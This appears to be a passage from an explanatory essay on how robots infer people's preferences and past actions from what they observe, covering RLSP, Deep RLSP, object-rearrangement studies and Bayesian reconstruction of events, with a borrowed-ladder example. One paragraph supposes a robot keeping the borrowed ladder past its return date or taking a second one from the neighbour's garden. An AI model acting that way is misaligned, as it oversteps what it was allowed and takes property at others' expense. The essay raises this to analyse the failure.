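*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* compares several such methods on a test called PARSEC, for which 72 people each arranged six sets of objects in a simulated pantry, fridge, cabinet, dresser or display shelf. The best method, ContextSortLM, used both a person's earlier arrangements and the current scene, and it put 59% of new objects where the person had put them. ConSOR used only the current scene and matched the person's placement for 37% of objects in familiar settings and 31% in new kinds of setting. The gap may not be due to history alone, because ContextSortLM runs on GPT-4 and ConSOR is a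 smaller model trained on the test's own data. Another small model, CFFM, used both earlier arrangements and the current scene but placed only 23% of objects correctly.

Earlier arrangements can still reveal that a person's choices vary, which the latest one alone can't. One person in the study put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions, so a robot that saw only one arrangement might mistake that shelf for a firm preference. But a series of arrangements, like the nightly photographs of the garden and shed, would not show whether anyone lent the ladder.

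Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, describe a person's preferences with four weights. They score an arrangement X by

R(X) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)

The four features are how well objects fit the space, how easily the person can reach the ones they use most, whether related objects are close together, and whether things are where most people expect them. The researchers wrote a questionnaire to estimate the weights and tested it with 63 people, who arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. A planner that used the participants' weights produced arrangements close to their own.

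People can understand and correct this short list of weights more easily than the 30 learned features of Deep RLSP. But Fashae and colleagues treat all sequences of actions that lead to the same arrangement as equivalent, partly so that a robot can't collect reward by repeatedly moving the same object. The score therefore can't depend on how the ladder reached the shed. If the household has used the ladder every day since Monday, the second feature favours putting it on the most convenient hook, even though it has to go back on Friday.

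### Two pasts, one shed

Let s be everything the robot can observe in the shed on Wednesday. By Bayes' theorem, its odds that the ladder was a gift and not a loan are

P(gift | s) / P(loan | s) = [P(s | gift) / P(s | loan)] × [P(gift) / P(loan)]

If gifts and loans are equally likely to leave the shed in state s, the ratio in the first brackets is 1, and looking doesn't change the robot's odds. A hundred more photographs of the same scene wouldn't change them either, and a sharper camera would change them only if it revealed a detail that is more likely after a gift than after a loan, or the reverse.

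Real sheds may contain weak clues. If households leave 60% of borrowed ladders by the door, ready to go back, but only 30% of ladders they received as gifts, finding a ladder by the door doubles the odds of a loan. Other clues are less useful than they look. Suppose the neighbour's name is on the ladder. This is unlikely if the household bought the ladder in a shop, say a chance of 1%, but it has a chance of 80% if the ladder came from him in any way:

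| How the ladder got there | Before looking | After seeing the name |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in a shop | 70% | 3% |
| Gift from the neighbour | 10% | 32% |
| Loan from the neighbour | 15% | 49% |
| Taken without asking | 5% | 16% |

The name almost rules out the shop, but the other three possibilities are still in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1.

Deep RLSP produces weights on features of the state, not estimates of any of these probabilities. Its autoencoder learns only features that help reconstruct the state. Two identical sheds have identical features, so they get the same reward whatever the weights are. "Owed" can't be one of the features, since no difference between the sheds corresponds to it. Even if the neighbour told the robot about the loan, the robot could not express this as a weight on its features.

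Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the autoencoder with a recurrent model when an agent sees only part of its world, because a recurrent model's state can encode earlier observations. They tried one in their simulations and found it too unreliable. If it worked, a robot that heard the neighbour say "until Friday" could keep the loan in its state and give it a weight, but a robot that arrived on Wednesday would have no such observation to encode.

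Like exact RLSP, the method may also treat the ladder's presence in the shed as something the household wants to last, which would give the robot a reason to keep the ladder past Friday. If one of the features is the number of ladders, the robot may fetch a second one from the neighbour's garden, as the robot in the apple world kept picking apples.

### Busy people and shared rooms

The same room can also result from different preferences. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot would struggle to infer how clean he wants it.

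In the model of choice behind RLSP, the probability that Bob tidies depends only on the difference in value between his options. Suppose one version of Bob values tidying at 2 but has urgent work that he values at 5. Another dislikes tidying, which he values at −3, and could instead sit on the sofa, which he values at 0. Tidying is worth 3 less than the alternative in both cases, so each Bob tidies on about 5% of evenings and their rooms are equally messy. On a free Sunday, when the best alternative to tidying is worth 0, the first Bob tidies with probability 0.88 and the second still with probability 0.05. A robot that had seen the first Bob's calendar could tell that his evenings were full, and avoid inferring from the messy room that he likes mess.

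Lindner and colleagues point out another difficulty, which is that many people shape any realistic environment at once, and each limits what the others can do. Their model, like RLSP, includes only one person, and they expect that handling several will require new algorithms. Suppose one flatmate moves the bin to the door every morning and another moves it back to the sink every evening. A robot that arrives at noon and one that arrives at midnight will infer opposite preferences, and neither will learn that the flatmates disagree.

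The ladder is in the shed partly because the household wanted to use it and the neighbour agreed to lend it until Friday. A model that represents only one person may reduce this agreement to a preference for having a ladder in the shed.

### How people read traces

*Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) tested how people work out what happened from what others leave behind. Forty participants saw 23 pictures of a small room, drawn as a grid of 7 × 7 squares. Each room had three possible goals in the corners, up to three doors, and a pile of cookie crumbs that someone had dropped on the way to one of the goals. Participants rated how likely it was that the person had entered through each door and was heading for each goal.

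The researchers compared the ratings with a model that reconstructs the person's path:

P(door, goal | crumbs) ∝ P(door, goal) × Σ P(crumbs | path) P(path | door, goal)

The sum covers all possible paths. In the model, efficient paths are more likely, and the crumbs are equally likely to fall anywhere along the path. A path of *n* steps therefore gives the observed crumbs a probability of 1/*n* if it passes through their square and 0 if it doesn't.

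The participants' average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94. A simpler model, based on features such as the distances from the crumbs to the doors and goals, reached only 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to the participants' answers. In rooms where two or three possibilities were about equally likely, both the participants and the model were undecided. Nobody had walked through these rooms, so the study could measure whether people reason like the model but not how often they are right about the past.

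In a second experiment, 160 participants also saw marks that recorded which doors or goals the same person had chosen on nine earlier visits. The correlation was 0.91. When the crumbs fit two doors equally well, such a record can still make one more likely. If the person came in by door 1 on seven visits and by door 2 on the other two, door 1 is the better guess for the tenth. But this is evidence about a habit, and the person may have used door 2 this time, just as a neighbour who usually lends his tools may have given this ladder away.

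In a third experiment, participants drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings correlated at 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment, which supports the idea that people infer goals by reconstructing events. A fourth experiment used two piles of crumbs and asked whether one or two people had been in the room. The model's correlation with people's answers fell to 0.76, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.91. So even in a nearly empty room, deciding how many people had been there seems harder to model than working out what one person did.

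Lopez-Brau and colleagues told participants that someone had been in the room and had gone straight to one of three known goals. This gave participants much of the information that a robot would need to find out for itself.

Their model was also slow. It simulated paths from the doors and rejected those that missed the crumbs, and an earlier version had needed over 300,000 simulated paths for each goal. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, reduced this to ten by starting at the observed state and simulating backwards, as Deep RLSP does, and then forwards to the goal. The technique comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most rays from a lamp never reach it. Ten samples gave a rough answer on harder problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates differed from those with 1,000 samples by 0.05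 in a simple grid and by 0.36 in a task with lettered blocks. Rejecting paths did much worse on the blocks task, with a difference of 0.99.

Chandra and colleagues also removed one of RLSP's assumptions. Their model allows the robot to arrive partway through someone's plan, and it considers pasts of every length. In the blocks task, a fire alarm interrupts someone who is spelling a word, and an observer has to guess the word from the unfinished stacks. The model's answers correlated strongly with those of 200 human participants.

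This is closer to the situation on Wednesday, when the household is partway through a loan. But the model gives each person a single final goal from a list supplied by the designer. Suppose the list includes "the ladder is in the neighbour's garden". Someone with only that goal would never have carried the ladder out of the garden, so the model would have to place the ladder in the shed at the start. To explain the real trip, the model would need to include a plan to borrow, use and return the ladder, and a promise that links those steps.

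People also know that some actions leave no trace. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger studied this understanding in children in *What happened here?*. If someone lifts an upturned cup full of rice and puts it back, some grains will probably stay on the table. If the cup covers a few large stones, they can do the same without leaving any sign. A clean table is therefore evidence that nobody lifted the cup of rice, but it is no evidence about whether anyone lifted the cup of stones. A spoken loan also leaves no trace, so an ordinary-looking shed is no reason to think that nobody lent anything.

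People sometimes leave marks on purpose to make up for this. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) describes how people put down small objects to show that a seat is taken, that something belongs to them or that others should not use a path. A coat keeps a chair free because others infer that someone left it there deliberately, not because it blocks the seat. After a while, people may simply learn what such objects mean. The neighbour could do the same by tying a "Please return by Friday" label to the ladder. The shed would then look different after a loan than after a gift, as long as nobody removed the label.

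### What testimony and logs add

An observation helps to separate two pasts only if one makes it more likely than the other. The neighbour's answer to a question on Wednesday can help because it depends on what he remembers of Monday. Suppose he says he lent the ladder. The chance that he would say this is 95% if he did lend it, 2% if he gave it away (he might be mistaken or have changed his mind), and 1% if the household bought it or took it. The probability of a loan was 49% after seeing the name, and his answer raises it to 98%.

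We can also calculate the value of asking. We assume, as before, that a proper sale earns 5 and a wrongful one earns −5, and that selling a stolen ladder also earns −5. After seeing the name, the robot estimates a 35% chance that it is allowed to sell the ladder. Selling would therefore earn 0.35 × 5 − 0.65 × 5 = −1.5 on average, so the robot should leave the ladder alone. If it could get a completely reliable answer first, it would sell only in the 35% of cases where this is allowed and earn about 1.8 on average. Asking is therefore worth up to 1.8, while looking round the shed again is worth nothing.

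Testimony can be indirect. In *Who went fishing?*, participants learn how much blame each member of a group received for a failure to coordinate, and infer from this what the members did and what they were capable of. A robot might likewise learn from the neighbour's reaction to hearing that the ladder is for sale, since surprise and anger are more likely if he lent it than if he gave it away.

A log can narrow down the pasts that a robot has to simulate. If the shed has an electronic lock that recorded every opening, RLSP's sum can leave out the pasts that don't match the record:

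p(s₀, log | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every past τ that ends in s₀ and matches the log

If the log shows that the door opened only once, at 10:00 on Monday, the agent can rule out every past in which the ladder arrived on Tuesday. It still can't tell whether the ladder was a gift or a loan, because the door would have opened the same way for both. To settle that, the log would have to include what the neighbour said or wrote.

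Testimony and logs, like records of commitments, can be false, and they can also depend on each other. In the example above, the neighbour's answer multiplies the odds of a loan over a gift by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. If a separate recording from Monday is equally reliable and its errors are independent of his, the two multiply the odds by about 2,256. But if the second source is a note that someone in the household wrote after talking to him on Wednesday, it only repeats his answer, and the robot should count the evidence once.
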